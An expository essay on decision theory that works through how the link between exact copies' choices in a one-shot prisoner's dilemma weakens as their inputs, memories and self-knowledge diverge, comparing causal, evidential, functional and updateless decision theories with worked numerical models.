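# How the link between copies' decisions weakens after their experiences diverge

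## Copies, the prisoner's dilemma and correlated decisions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Some of it concerns agents whose choices are correlated although neither affects the other. The simplest example is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Copies that start from the same state and receive the same inputs must choose alike, and several decision theories conclude that they should cooperate, even if each cares only about itself. That conclusion depends heavily on the copies being the same. If they continue to exist after the copying, they will have different experiences and memories and may stand to gain different amounts, and it is not obvious how much of the argument still applies.

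### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives up some amount so that the other gains a larger amount, while a player who defects gives up nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting leaves a player better off by exactly the amount they would have given up. But both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, because each receives more than they give up. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards.

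In a survival game devised by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, a player who cooperates accepts a 1% risk of dying, and a player who defects exposes the other player to a 2% risk. His players are strangers from two civilisations, but the same calculation applies to copies.

*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an essay on decision theory, uses money instead. Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money for itself and does not care about its copies. The authorities copy it perfectly, place the two copies far apart, and show both the same simulated room, with the same whiteboard and markers. Each copy can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself.

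| Choices | Survival game: this copy's risk of death | Carlsmith's game: this copy's money |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1% | $1,000,000 |
| This copy cooperates, the other defects | about 3% | $0 |
| This copy defects, the other cooperates | 0% | $1,001,000 |
| Both defect | 2% | $1,000 |

For Carlsmith's twins, the two middle rows cannot happen. In a deterministic program, the current state and input determine the next state. The copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs, so they stay identical until each presses a button. Nothing inside the simulation can make them differ. If one copy tosses a coin to make itself unpredictable, the other does too, and both coins land the same way. They could not make their whiteboards differ even for the ten million dollars that Carlsmith imagines as a prize. The only possible outcomes are therefore $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each.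 The program and its inputs already determine which will happen, but while a copy is still deliberating, both are open as far as it can tell.

### Four theories on the perfect case

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects and ignores whatever the act is merely evidence for. It assigns some probability *p* to the other copy's cooperating, and uses the same *p* for both acts because neither can affect the other copy's choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work this through in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* for a small version of the game, in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1. In Carlsmith's game, a copy that starts out 99% sure the other will defect expects $10,000 from cooperating and $11,000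 from defecting. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so both copies defect and each leaves with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news about the world. For each act, it asks how likely the other copy is to cooperate *given* that act, rather than holding *p* fixed. For perfect twins, that probability is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement between CDT and EDT to the decision matrix, the table that sets an agent's acts against the possible states of the world. CDT requires the states to be causally independent of the acts, while EDT requires them to be probabilistically independent. "The other copy cooperates" meets the causal requirement but not the probabilistic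 one, so a CDT agent can argue that defecting is better in either state and an EDT agent cannot. EDT does need the agent to be at least slightly unsure what it will do. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent cannot condition on an act that has probability zero, so an agent certain of its choice cannot evaluate the alternative.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. They compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 knows what the other will return. In their formal version, a CDT agent evaluates an act by changing a variable for its physical movement, while an FDT agent changes a variable for the output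 of its decision function on its particular inputs. Perfect twins run the same function on the same inputs, so one variable determines which button each presses, and the FDT agent cooperates.

FDT and EDT agree here, but for different reasons. If two calculators both happen to be pink, that gives an FDT agent no reason to think that a change in one would go with a change in the other. The agent needs a computation that both carry out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out in general which things depend on a shared computation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The problem matters little for exact twins, but it matters a good deal once the twins have diverged.

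Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name. Dai describes the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as one input. It picks the output that it would most like returned wherever the same program, or a logically equivalent one, runs on that input. In the now-standard formulation, set out in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT agent follows the policy that looks best by its beliefs before it observed anything, where a policy assigns an act to every input the agent might receive. CDT and EDT agents instead look for the best act after they have taken their observations into account. Perfect twins face a single shared input, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, and the UDT agent cooperates because it treats both copies' acts as the output of one algorithm. An agent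 that regards its twin's policy as causally separate from its own can select the best policy and still defect, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out.

People disagreed about these verdicts long before FDT or UDT. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would not take a further thousand dollars. Anyone who would take the thousand has the same reason to defect against a copy.

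### How strong a link cooperation needs

Once the copies are less than perfectly alike, the two middle rows of the table come back, and an agent that reasons evidentially needs to know how likely they are. The quantity that matters is the decision correlation, C:

C = P(the other cooperates, given that this copy cooperates) − P(the other cooperates, given that this copy defects)

The probabilities are those of the deciding copy, given everything it knows when it decides. C is 1 − 0 = 1 for perfect twins and 0 for two players whose choices are unrelated.

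C is different from the agreement rate, which is how often two copies make the same choice. Two agents that each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other, will agree in 90.5% of their games (0.95² + 0.05²). But an agent that knows both frequencies, and knows that the choices are independent, assigns a 95% probability to the other cooperating whatever it does itself, so C is zero.

How large C must be follows in one line. If "cost" is what a copy gives up by cooperating and "gain" is what it receives when the other cooperates, then

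expected advantage of cooperating = gain × C − cost, which is positive exactly when C > cost ÷ gain.

That ratio is the cooperation threshold. The formula assumes that a copy is selfish and gives up the same amount by cooperating whatever the other does. Carlsmith stipulates that his copies do not care about each other, because caring would give them a further reason to cooperate.

In the survival game, cooperating adds one percentage point to a player's risk and the other player's cooperation removes two, so the threshold is 0.5. In Carlsmith's game, the threshold is $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.001. Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs have the same ratio as the survival game's. They consider an opponent guaranteed to match the agent's act 90% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so C is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the 0.5 threshold. Calculating the expected payoffs directly gives the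 same result, with 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, and Soares and Fallenstein recommend cooperating.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.001 matters more than either number, because it means that whether cooperation survives divergence depends on the stakes. Suppose that two copies have drifted apart until C is only 0.2. In Carlsmith's game, cooperating still has an expected advantage of $199,000, so an evidential reasoner cooperates. In the survival game, cooperating raises a copy's own risk of death by 0.6 percentage points, so the same reasoner defects.

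This arithmetic doesn't affect a CDT agent's choice, because the agent ignores C however large it is. An FDT agent considers a related question: how much would the other copy's act change if the agent's own decision function returned a different output? For perfect twins, this question has the same answer as the evidential one, but the answers can differ once the copies' experiences diverge.

### From the copying to the choice

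Carlsmith puts the copying on a Monday and the choice on a Friday. The copying leaves two agents, the original and its copy, in exactly the same state. During the week, each takes in information from its surroundings and stores some of it. On Friday, each learns the terms of the game and presses a button. If the week has been identical for both, their Monday state, their program and their shared inputs determine what both will do on Friday. Divergence is any difference between the two agents that arises after the copying.

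Even for a CDT agent, it matters whether a choice comes before or after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause both copies to cooperate and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. It would decline the same rewrite after the copying, because it would then believe that it could not affect the other copy's decision.

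Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that the copies' button choices would stay strongly correlated despite small copying errors, some randomness in the environment, or different-coloured hats. One reason, given in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to his essay, is that cooperation requires only that both parties run the same decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. Two copies might draw quite different things on their whiteboards and still press the same button. On this view, a difference matters only if it affects the part of the agent that makes this choice.

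Copies' decisions can diverge because their inputs differ, as when one copy reads a notice on Friday that the other never sees. A deterministic program may return different outputs for different inputs, so the copies are no longer guaranteed to choose alike. Each copy then has to judge whether its choice on its own input is still evidence of the other's choice on a different input. Chance events mostly act by changing the inputs too, as when a coin lands differently in the two copies' rooms, but they can also disturb the computation itself. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a cosmic ray striking one calculator's circuitry, and they hold that such imperfections weaken the link without removing it.

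A copy's new memories can also make its choice less informative about its twin's. During the week, it may learn something about its twin, or about its own habits of choice, that already gives it the information it would have gained from its decision. This knowledge *screens off* the choice, so the copy learns nothing more about its twin's choice from its own. C can then drop to zero even though the two copies still press the same button every time. A copy with its own past therefore has to consider how much it can still learn from its choice.

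Copies' payoffs can also diverge while everything else stays close. Suppose that cooperating costs one copy $1,000 and the other $400,000, and that each would still receive $1,000,000 if the other cooperated. The first copy has reason to cooperate if C is above 0.001, and the second if C is above 0.4. If both put C at 0.1, the first has reason to cooperate and the second to defect, though they reason the same way. The first copy must then ask whether its own willingness to cooperate is evidence about a twin for whom cooperating costs 400 times as much.

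## How different inputs make copies choose differently

An input can change a copy's choice only by changing the reasoning behind it. Two copies that receive different inputs may reason differently, but they may still make the same choice.

### Hats, copying errors and randomness

Carlsmith grants that small copying errors, a random environment, or a blue hat on one copy and a red hat on the other might stop a copy from controlling exactly what appears on its twin's whiteboard. He says a copy should take account of whatever correlation remains between their button choices, but he doesn't estimate how strong it would be in any of these cases.

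A hat changes a copy's input but not its program. A copying error changes the program or its stored state, so the copies could choose differently even on identical inputs. An error in a memory of a holiday probably won't affect the choice on Friday, but an error in the part of the agent that compares payoffs might. A random environment keeps producing new differences between the copies for as long as they run.

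Randomness also gives the copies an option that perfect twins lack. Their coins can now land differently, so a copy can break the link with its twin by letting a coin decide, but it has no good reason to. *A Case for Cooperation*, an essay on prisoner's dilemmas between players with dependent choices, considers two prisoners who settle on the same probability *p* of staying silent and then act on it independently. Each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both talk. If only one talks, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. Each prisoner then expects to serve 2 − *p* years, which is lowest when *p* is 1. Copies that would settle on the same probability therefore do best by cooperating with certainty.

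Each copy can also tell from its hat which one it is. This matters because some people try to reconcile CDT with taking only one box in Newcomb's problem by supposing that the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Carlsmith replies that a copy in a blue hat knows it isn't the one in the red hat, and that it should still cooperate if the two choices are correlated enough. Its reason for cooperating therefore can't be uncertainty about which copy it is.

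Whether hat colour affects the copies' choices depends on the rule they follow. If the rule is to cooperate whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, hat colour is irrelevant and the copies choose alike. Now suppose the program contains either the rule "cooperate only in a blue hat" or the rule "cooperate only in a red hat", and the copy in blue doesn't know which. If it cooperates, it learns that the program contains the blue rule, so its twin in red is defecting. Each copy's cooperation is conclusive evidence that the other defects, and C is −1, even though both run exactly the same program.

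Few agents would choose by hat colour, but many let irrelevant details affect their decisions in less obvious ways. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Nate Soares says that an agent can make a choice using the details of its day and its recent train of thought, or it can reduce the situation to a simple, abstract problem and solve that. He imagines playing a game with Carlsmith that turns out, after some arithmetic, to be a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can settle for a hare alone. Both would notice this, do the same calculation and reach the same conclusion. If they instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably draw different pictures, even if both aimed for the most obvious one. Soares and Carlsmith aren't copies, but they would match in the stag hunt because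 the calculation is simple and both know how to do it.

An agent that hasn't made up its mind about decision theory may find a prisoner's dilemma against a copy hard to decide. Soares observes that when someone is still wavering over Newcomb's problem, much more about them affects the choice, including their personality and whatever arguments they have just heard. The same should hold for an undecided agent after copying. If one copy comes across a good defence of CDT on Wednesday and the other doesn't, they may well press different buttons on Friday. Copies of an agent that had settled the question before Monday would be much less likely to diverge in this way.

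To Carlsmith, the case for cooperating feels strongest when a copy's twin will do whatever the copy does, whatever the copy's reasons. Copies that differ a little no longer match in this way. With only toy money at stake, even minor psychological differences might quickly lead them to experiment in different ways. But he holds that the correlation that matters is the one under the real incentives, so two copies that match only when a million dollars is at stake should still cooperate in that case. Differences in how the twins doodle should therefore worry a copy less than inputs that bear on the choice itself, such as a light showing that its twin has already chosen.

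### Departures from a shared default

A simple model shows how quickly C falls when differences do affect the choice. Suppose the original had a default on Monday, either to cooperate or to defect, and each copy independently has a probability *e* of departing from it by Friday. A copy doesn't know what the default was and considers both acts equally likely.

If a copy cooperates, the default was to cooperate with probability 1 − *e*. If it defects, that probability is only *e*. The copy's choice therefore shifts the probability of a cooperative default by 1 − 2*e*. The default affects the twin's choice to the same degree, which brings in the same factor again:

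C = (1 − 2*e*)²

The departure rates below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation. The last two columns give the expected advantage of cooperating in the two games introduced earlier.

| Chance that each copy departs | Agreement rate | C | Survival game (percentage points of risk avoided) | Carlsmith's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.81 | +0.62 | +$809,000 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | +0.28 | +$639,000 |
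| 15% | 74.5% | 0.49 | −0.02 | +$489,000 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.16 | −0.68 | +$159,000 |
| 49% | 50.02% | 0.0004 | −1.00 | −$600 |

In the survival game, a selfish evidential reasoner stops cooperating once *e* passes about 14.6%, when the copies still make the same choice 75% of the time. In Carlsmith's game, the same reasoner keeps cooperating until *e* reaches about 48.4%, when the copies make the same choice 50.05% of the time, barely more often than they would by chance.

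The square arises because both copies have new experiences. If one copy stays in storage until Friday, only the other can depart, and C is 1 − 2*e*. A 10% chance of departure then leaves C at 0.8 instead of 0.64.

*A Case for Cooperation* describes the same causal structure for two siblings, whose similar upbringing and values influence both their choices. Someone who knew everything about these shared influences might find the siblings' choices independent, but for anyone else, each choice is evidence about the influences and therefore about the other choice. The model's results therefore depend on how unsure a copy is about its default. If a copy is already 90% confident that the default was to cooperate, and each copy still departs from it 10% of the time, the copies agree in 82% of cases, as before, but C drops from 0.64 to 0.39. If such a copy finds itself defecting, it can suspect that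 it has departed from a cooperative default, and that departure is not evidence that its twin will defect.

### How small differences add up

A copy has many experiences in a week, most of them trivial. Suppose each experience the copies don't share has a 1% chance of breaking the link between their decisions, after which they choose independently. The probability that the link remains after *n* such experiences is 0.99ⁿ.

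That probability is also C. Buhler, who studied when two players' choices are linked, gives the reason in an appendix to a 2022 proposal. Let α be the probability that the choices are linked, so that both players must choose alike, and let Γ be the probability that the other player cooperates if the choices aren't linked. A player who cooperates should expect the other to cooperate with probability α + Γ(1 − α), and a player who defects should expect the other to cooperate with probability Γ(1 − α). These probabilities differ by α.

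At a risk of 1% per difference, C falls below 0.5 at the 69th difference and below 0.001 at the 688th. Suppose one difference arises every waking hour, sixteen a day, starting on Monday morning. A selfish evidential reasoner would then stop cooperating in the survival game on Friday, the day of Carlsmith's choice, but would keep cooperating in Carlsmith's own game for about six weeks. The 1% is arbitrary, but the ratio between the two periods hardly depends on it, because C has to halve once to reach 0.5 and about ten times to reach 0.001. At a risk of 0.1% per difference, cooperation would end at the 693rd difference in the survival game and at the 6,905th in Carlsmith's.

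A copy can reach the same verdicts by splitting the problem into two cases. If the link has survived, cooperating brings the copy the gain from the other's cooperation minus the cost of its own. If the link has broken, the copy loses the cost and gains nothing. Weighting the cases by α and 1 − α gives gain × α − cost, the formula for the cooperation threshold. Soares defends this method in reply to people who say that real predictors are never perfect. He says the leading decision theories agree on how to combine cases, so any dispute between them must concern the case in which the predictor is accurate. He has sketched a proof of this but says he hasn't had it machine-checked. If he is right, the copies' imperfection reduces the weight of the case that CDT and its rivals disagree about, but doesn't settle their disagreement.

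In some games, the threshold for cooperating depends on what a copy expects its twin to do if the link has broken. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting whatever the twin does, and the *Appendix* puts the threshold at 1/3. If the lone defector gets 5 instead, cooperating earns 2 less against a cooperator but still 1 less against a defector. The threshold is then (Γ + 1) ÷ (Γ + 3), where Γ is the probability that an unlinked twin cooperates, so it lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Buhler leaves open how a copy should estimate Γ. At 1% per difference, cooperation ends somewhere between the 69th and 110th differences, and it ends sooner if the copy expects an unlinked twin to cooperate.

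The weakest assumption here is that every difference carries a separate risk. A copy that spends the week in a green room has thousands of experiences that differ from those of a copy in a yellow room. But if the first hour of green didn't affect its choice, the next hundred probably won't either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent's decision is insensitive to all such differences, and a 50% chance that each one carries a 2% risk. The first difference still has a 1% chance of breaking the link, but C is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ, which is about 0.62 after 69 differences and never falls to 0.5. The reasoner that would have defected on Friday now cooperates in the survival game indefinitely, though by a shrinking margin.

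The assumption can also make the link look too strong. Two differences that are harmless separately may together weaken the link, as when a copy learns that its twin wears a red hat and later picks up a dislike of people in red hats. A single experience, such as reading that defence of CDT, may carry far more than a 1% risk. On the other hand, the link might recover if two copies whose thinking has drifted apart read the same clear statement of the problem on Friday and both work through it from the beginning. To estimate C, a copy therefore needs some idea of which differences its decision is sensitive to, not just a count of them.

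### Buhler's conditions for linked choices

Buhler's proposal approaches this from the other side, by asking what two agents must have in common for their choices to be linked in a particular game. It gives three conditions:

- **Compatible decision theories.** The agents' decision theories must be similar in the respects that matter to the game. An agent that follows CDT and one that follows EDT fail this condition, because the first defects whatever it believes about the link.
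- **Linked ways of forming beliefs.** In the situation they are in, the agents must reach similar beliefs when given similar evidence, and neither can change its way of forming beliefs on its own.
- **Compatible evidence.** What each agent has seen must lead it to similar beliefs about the game and about the other player.

A player can rarely be certain of any of these. Buhler says that the player needs significant credence in all three, with the payoffs determining how much is enough. The player must also accept that this kind of link is a reason to cooperate, which a CDT agent denies.

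One of Buhler's examples shows why the first condition, sharing a decision theory, isn't enough. John and Arif both follow EDT. John believes that this links their choices. Arif believes that the other two conditions must also hold, and that at least one of them doesn't. They apply the same theory to different beliefs, so they reach different conclusions about whether to cooperate.

Two agents can make the same choice without being linked. Two unrelated CDT agents both defect, so their agreement rate is 100%, but Buhler regards this as a coincidence. A CDT agent and its perfect copy also both defect, and they are linked, since whatever one did the other would do. The agent defects anyway because it gives this link no weight.

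Copies satisfy all three conditions at the moment of copying. Their evidence is the first thing to differ afterwards. Different hats are different evidence, but they are compatible as long as neither copy draws any conclusion about the game from them. Evidence can then change a copy's decision theory or its way of forming beliefs. The copy that reads the defence of CDT may adopt CDT, and a copy that falls for a fraud may become slower to believe what people tell it. Copying errors can damage either one without any new evidence. The copies don't have to remain identical, though. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a later essay on cooperation between distant agents whose choices are correlated, points out that two agents can meet Buhler's conditions without having the same values, memories or tastes.

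A commenter on the proposal objected that the second and third conditions are unnecessary. Suppose Alice and Bob happen to reach the same beliefs from completely different evidence and in completely different ways. Both use the same decision procedure, and each believes that they share both their beliefs and this procedure. The commenter thought they should clearly cooperate, in which case it doesn't matter how they formed their beliefs. The commenter accepted that, in practice, agents will usually need similar evidence and similar ways of thinking to end up with the right beliefs.

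Buhler replied that two agents can't create a link by believing in one. Suppose Bob is a program that always cooperates, and Alice believes that her choice is linked to his. Given that belief, she should cooperate. But Bob would cooperate even if she defected, so her belief is false, and she would do better if she realised this. Buhler argued that one has to know how the agents came to hold such a belief to know whether it is justified.

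This example doesn't fully answer the objection, because the commenter's Bob uses the same decision procedure as Alice, unlike a program that always cooperates. If Alice and Bob apply the same procedure to the same beliefs, they will get the same result wherever the beliefs came from, and an FDT agent would treat the two results as the output of a single computation. The commenter is also right about what Alice should do, at least by evidential standards, since C depends only on the deciding agent's own probabilities.

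But Alice starts with the belief that Bob thinks as she does, while a copy that has spent a week apart from its twin has to find out whether that is still true. It can't look inside the other room, so it has to reason from the fact that they started out identical and whatever it may know about what each has seen since. Those are the things the commenter wanted to leave out. By the end of the exchange, Buhler suspected that the two of them mostly agreed and were describing the same thing in different terms.

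Two copies that have diverged never share all their beliefs, because one believes its hat is blue and the other believes its hat is red. The commenter's argument can apply to them only if they share the beliefs that their decision procedure uses. Most procedures won't use beliefs about hat colour, but they will almost certainly use a copy's beliefs about its twin.

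## How memories and self-knowledge remove the evidence in a choice

An evidential reasoner cooperates with its twin because its own choice is evidence about its twin's. The more it already knows about what its twin will do, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose that on Wednesday one copy finds a log of forty earlier games in which the original always cooperated. It now expects its twin to cooperate on Friday, and would expect this even if it were about to defect itself. The two copies may still make the same choice, but this copy learns very little about its twin's choice from its own.

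When a fact completely screens off a copy's choice, C is zero. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) gives a deliberately artificial example for Newcomb's problem, in which an agent feels a tickle in its left little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box, and never otherwise. An agent that feels the tickle already knows the money is there. Its choice can't add evidence about that, so even an evidential reasoner takes both boxes.

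Christiano says that C is really hard to estimate for the two strangers in his survival game, and might be extremely small. He thinks ordinary experience, such as having seen other people play the prisoner's dilemma, probably screens off much of the correlation. Copies start with a far stronger link than strangers do, but they can lose it in the same way.

### Watching others choose

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives a model for calculating how fast this happens. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last minute, each can cancel that payment and send $1,000 to herself instead. The payoffs are the same as in Carlsmith's game, so the cooperation threshold is again 0.001.

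Alice and Sue are embezzlers who aren't copies of each other. Some fraction *q* of embezzlers would cooperate in their situation. Alice doesn't know *q*, but she considers herself and Sue typical, so her own choice is evidence about *q*, and therefore about Sue's choice.

Neal represents Alice's uncertainty by a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution, a standard way of describing beliefs about an unknown proportion. It is roughly what she would believe after seeing 2*a* embezzlers choose, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice then counts as one more observation. If she cooperates, her distribution becomes Beta(*a* + 1, *a*), which has a mean of (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1). If she defects, it becomes Beta(*a*, *a* + 1), with a mean of *a*/(2*a* + 1). The mean is her probability that Sue cooperates, so

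C = (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1) − *a*/(2*a* + 1) = 1/(2*a* + 1)

If Alice initially thinks every value of *q* is equally likely, *a* is 1 and C is 1/3. That is more than enough for Carlsmith's game but too little for the survival game. Neal calculates that an evidential reasoner with Alice's payoffs cooperates as long as her knowledge is equivalent to having observed fewer than about 1,000 choices, evenly split.

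If Alice starts with the uniform prior and watches *n* other people choose, C is 1/(*n* + 3) whether or not their choices split evenly. After ten choices, it is 1/13. But the chance that she and Sue will act alike depends a great deal on what those people chose.

| What Alice has seen | Chance that she and Sue choose alike | C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.7% | 0.333 |
| Ten people, five of them cooperating | 53.8% | 0.077 |
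| Ten people, all cooperating | 85.9% | 0.077 |
| A hundred people, all cooperating | 98.1% | 0.010 |

By the last row, Alice is nearly certain that she and Sue will do the same thing, but her choice is about 34 times less informative than when she had seen nobody.

The uniform prior is wrong for copies. A copy would expect either nearly all agents like itself to cooperate or nearly all to defect, which corresponds to a value of *a* close to zero. With *a* = 0.1, a copy expects to match its twin 92% of the time, and C is 0.83. Suppose the authorities made a dozen copies, and this one finds out what a third copy did in the same game. C falls to 0.45, already too low for the survival game. After the copy learns what ten others did, C is 0.09, hardly more than the 0.077 that Alice has after watching ten strangers. C started high because the copies shared a strong tendency whose direction they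 didn't know, and ten observations are enough to reveal the direction.

Real copies would lose less evidence than this. Neal's model assumes that once *q* is known, nothing else connects one member's choice with another's. But two copies that share a room, or a rare memory that the other ten lack, could remain linked in ways that the other ten's choices do not reveal.

Neal accepts that an evidential reasoner would cooperate in Alice's place, but he thinks it would be wrong to do so. If embezzlers from a single population are paired at random, cooperators end up with $1,000 less on average than defectors. Cooperators can do better than defectors only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and people meet partners from their own group. Even then, Neal says, Alice should defect, because she can't control which group she belongs to. He attributes the remaining discomfort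 with defecting to a moral intuition, which doesn't apply in a game whose players don't care about each other.

Copies fall into groups with different default choices. Suppose the authorities copy many different agents, half of which cooperate by default, and each copy has a 10% chance of departing from its default. Cooperating copies would then average $820,000 and defecting copies $181,000. A CDT agent can still give Neal's answer, that no copy chose which agent it was copied from. But another of his arguments doesn't apply well to copies. He says that Sue is no better a simulation of Alice than of any other embezzler of her type, so nothing about the game concerns Alice individually. A copy's twin, however, is a much better guide to that copy than to anyone else.

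Neal favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, but only because the participant may be the simulation. That possibility wouldn't give a selfish copy a reason to cooperate in Carlsmith's game, where cooperating benefits only the other copy.

### Agreement without evidence

The shared-default model shows the same gap between agreement and C. With a 10% chance of departure, the copies agree in 82% of cases regardless of what they know about the default, but C falls from 0.64 to 0.39 once a copy is 90% sure that the default was to cooperate. A copy that has read the log could be 99% sure.

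If this copy cooperates, its confidence in a cooperative default rises to 99.9%. If it defects, its confidence falls only to 91.7%, because a departure from the default (a 10% chance) is a much more likely explanation than a misleading log (a 1% chance). Its probability that the twin cooperates is 89.9% if it cooperates and 83.3% if it defects, so C is about 0.07.

In the survival game, cooperating would raise this copy's own risk of death by 0.87 percentage points, so it defects if it is a selfish evidential reasoner. In Carlsmith's game, it still expects to gain about $65,000 by cooperating. It would defect there only if it were even more certain of the default. At 99.99% certainty, C is 0.0007, just under the threshold.

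The more confident an evidential reasoner already is that its twin will cooperate, the less its own cooperation can raise that confidence. So two copies that have both read about the original's long history of cooperating may both defect.

But if both copies would depart after doing this calculation, they were wrong to trust the record. The calculation assumes a 10% departure rate, but its result gives a copy a new reason to depart. If its twin has read the same log and is doing the same calculation, the twin has that reason too. The log predicts the twin's decision well only if that decision still comes from the habits that produced the log. If both copies are reasoning afresh, each copy's conclusion may be stronger evidence about the other's than the figure of 0.07 suggests.

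### When the twin has already chosen

Carlsmith considers a copy that sees a light come on, indicating that its twin has already chosen. The twin saw no such light. The timing doesn't remove the evidence that the copy's choice gives about the twin's, because the copy still doesn't know what the twin did, and an unknown past choice can be correlated with a present one as easily as an unknown future choice can.

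But seeing the light may change how the copy reasons. Carlsmith imagines someone deciding that they might as well defect, since the other choice is already made and they can't affect it. The twin saw no light, so it had no reason to think this. Carlsmith says the copy should therefore ask whether cooperating *after seeing a light* makes it more likely that the twin cooperated *without seeing one*, and he leaves the answer open.

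To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the copies would match perfectly without the light, and the copy thinks they would be equally likely to both cooperate or both defect. Suppose also that the light has a 50% chance of having no effect on the copy and a 50% chance of making it defect regardless. If the copy cooperates, the light can't have affected it, so its twin cooperated too. If it defects, the light may have caused that, and there is still a 1/3 chance that the twin cooperated. C is therefore 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, enough for either game.

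The twin's figure is different if it knows, when it chooses, that the other copy will see a light. The other copy then has a 50% chance of cooperating if the twin cooperates and no chance if the twin defects, so the twin's C is 1/2. This is exactly the threshold in the survival game. The twin, which chooses first, is therefore indifferent in that game, while the copy that chooses second has a clear reason to cooperate.

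If the copy learns *what* its twin did, however, the probability that the twin cooperated is 1 or 0 whatever the copy does, so C is zero and a selfish evidential reasoner defects. Carlsmith notes that even a deterministic copy can defect after learning that its twin cooperated, provided the twin received a different input. If both copies had received the message that the other cooperated, either both would cooperate or the message would be false.

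Human players behave differently when they know the other player's move. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky reported that 3% of players cooperated when they knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. If people cooperated mainly to repay cooperation, the rate should have been highest when they knew the other player had cooperated.

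Evidential reasoning would produce this pattern, because a player can treat their own move as a clue to what similar people do only while they don't know the other's move. Shafir and Tversky instead think that people facing uncertainty often fail to work through each possibility in turn, and so violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would choose an act if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it hadn't, should choose it when they don't know. The cooperation rates fit both explanations, since on either one cooperation should fall once the uncertainty is gone.

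Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 of their participants a version of Newcomb's problem. They told the participants that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted this one, and that 92% of those who took the single box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. The single box was chosen by 65%. There was no such program, and Neal adds that the stakes were about a dollar and the participants spent little time deliberating, so he doesn't count it as a true Newcomb problem. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices. Neal thinks this overstates how well such a rule could predict, because they chose it using the same 40 people.

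Under EDT, what these participants should have concluded depends on how they thought the program worked. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, supposed they thought it detected whatever caused their initial inclinations. In that case, they could feel the inclination before choosing, so they would learn nothing more from the choice, and EDT would agree with CDT that they should take both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this. But Ahmed's point doesn't require anyone to observe another player, because an agent may be able to screen off its choice just by knowing its own mind.

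### The tickle defence

The argument comes from a problem in which Susan believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, but a simple application of EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

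Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Susan can notice this desire, the "tickle", before she decides. The desire is already evidence that she has the lesion, and once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence. Neal finds this reply too clever. He suspects that people approve of Susan's smoking because they are thinking causally, and that the tickle is a later attempt to explain their approval without mentioning causes.

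Ellery Eells, the philosopher who developed the defence most fully, extended it from cravings to beliefs and desires in general. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out his argument in three claims:

- A rational agent's choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and its deliberation, and the agent knows this.
- The agent is aware, or aware enough, of all of these.
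- If the agent sometimes fails to do what it has chosen, it has no reason to expect those failures to favour one act over the other.

Whatever links the agent's choice to something the choice doesn't cause must then work through the agent's beliefs, desires and deliberation. The agent already knows about those, so its choice gives it no new evidence. Eells, quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, says that EDT gives correct advice, by which he means the advice that CDT gives, to a decision maker who appropriately monitors its own deliberation.

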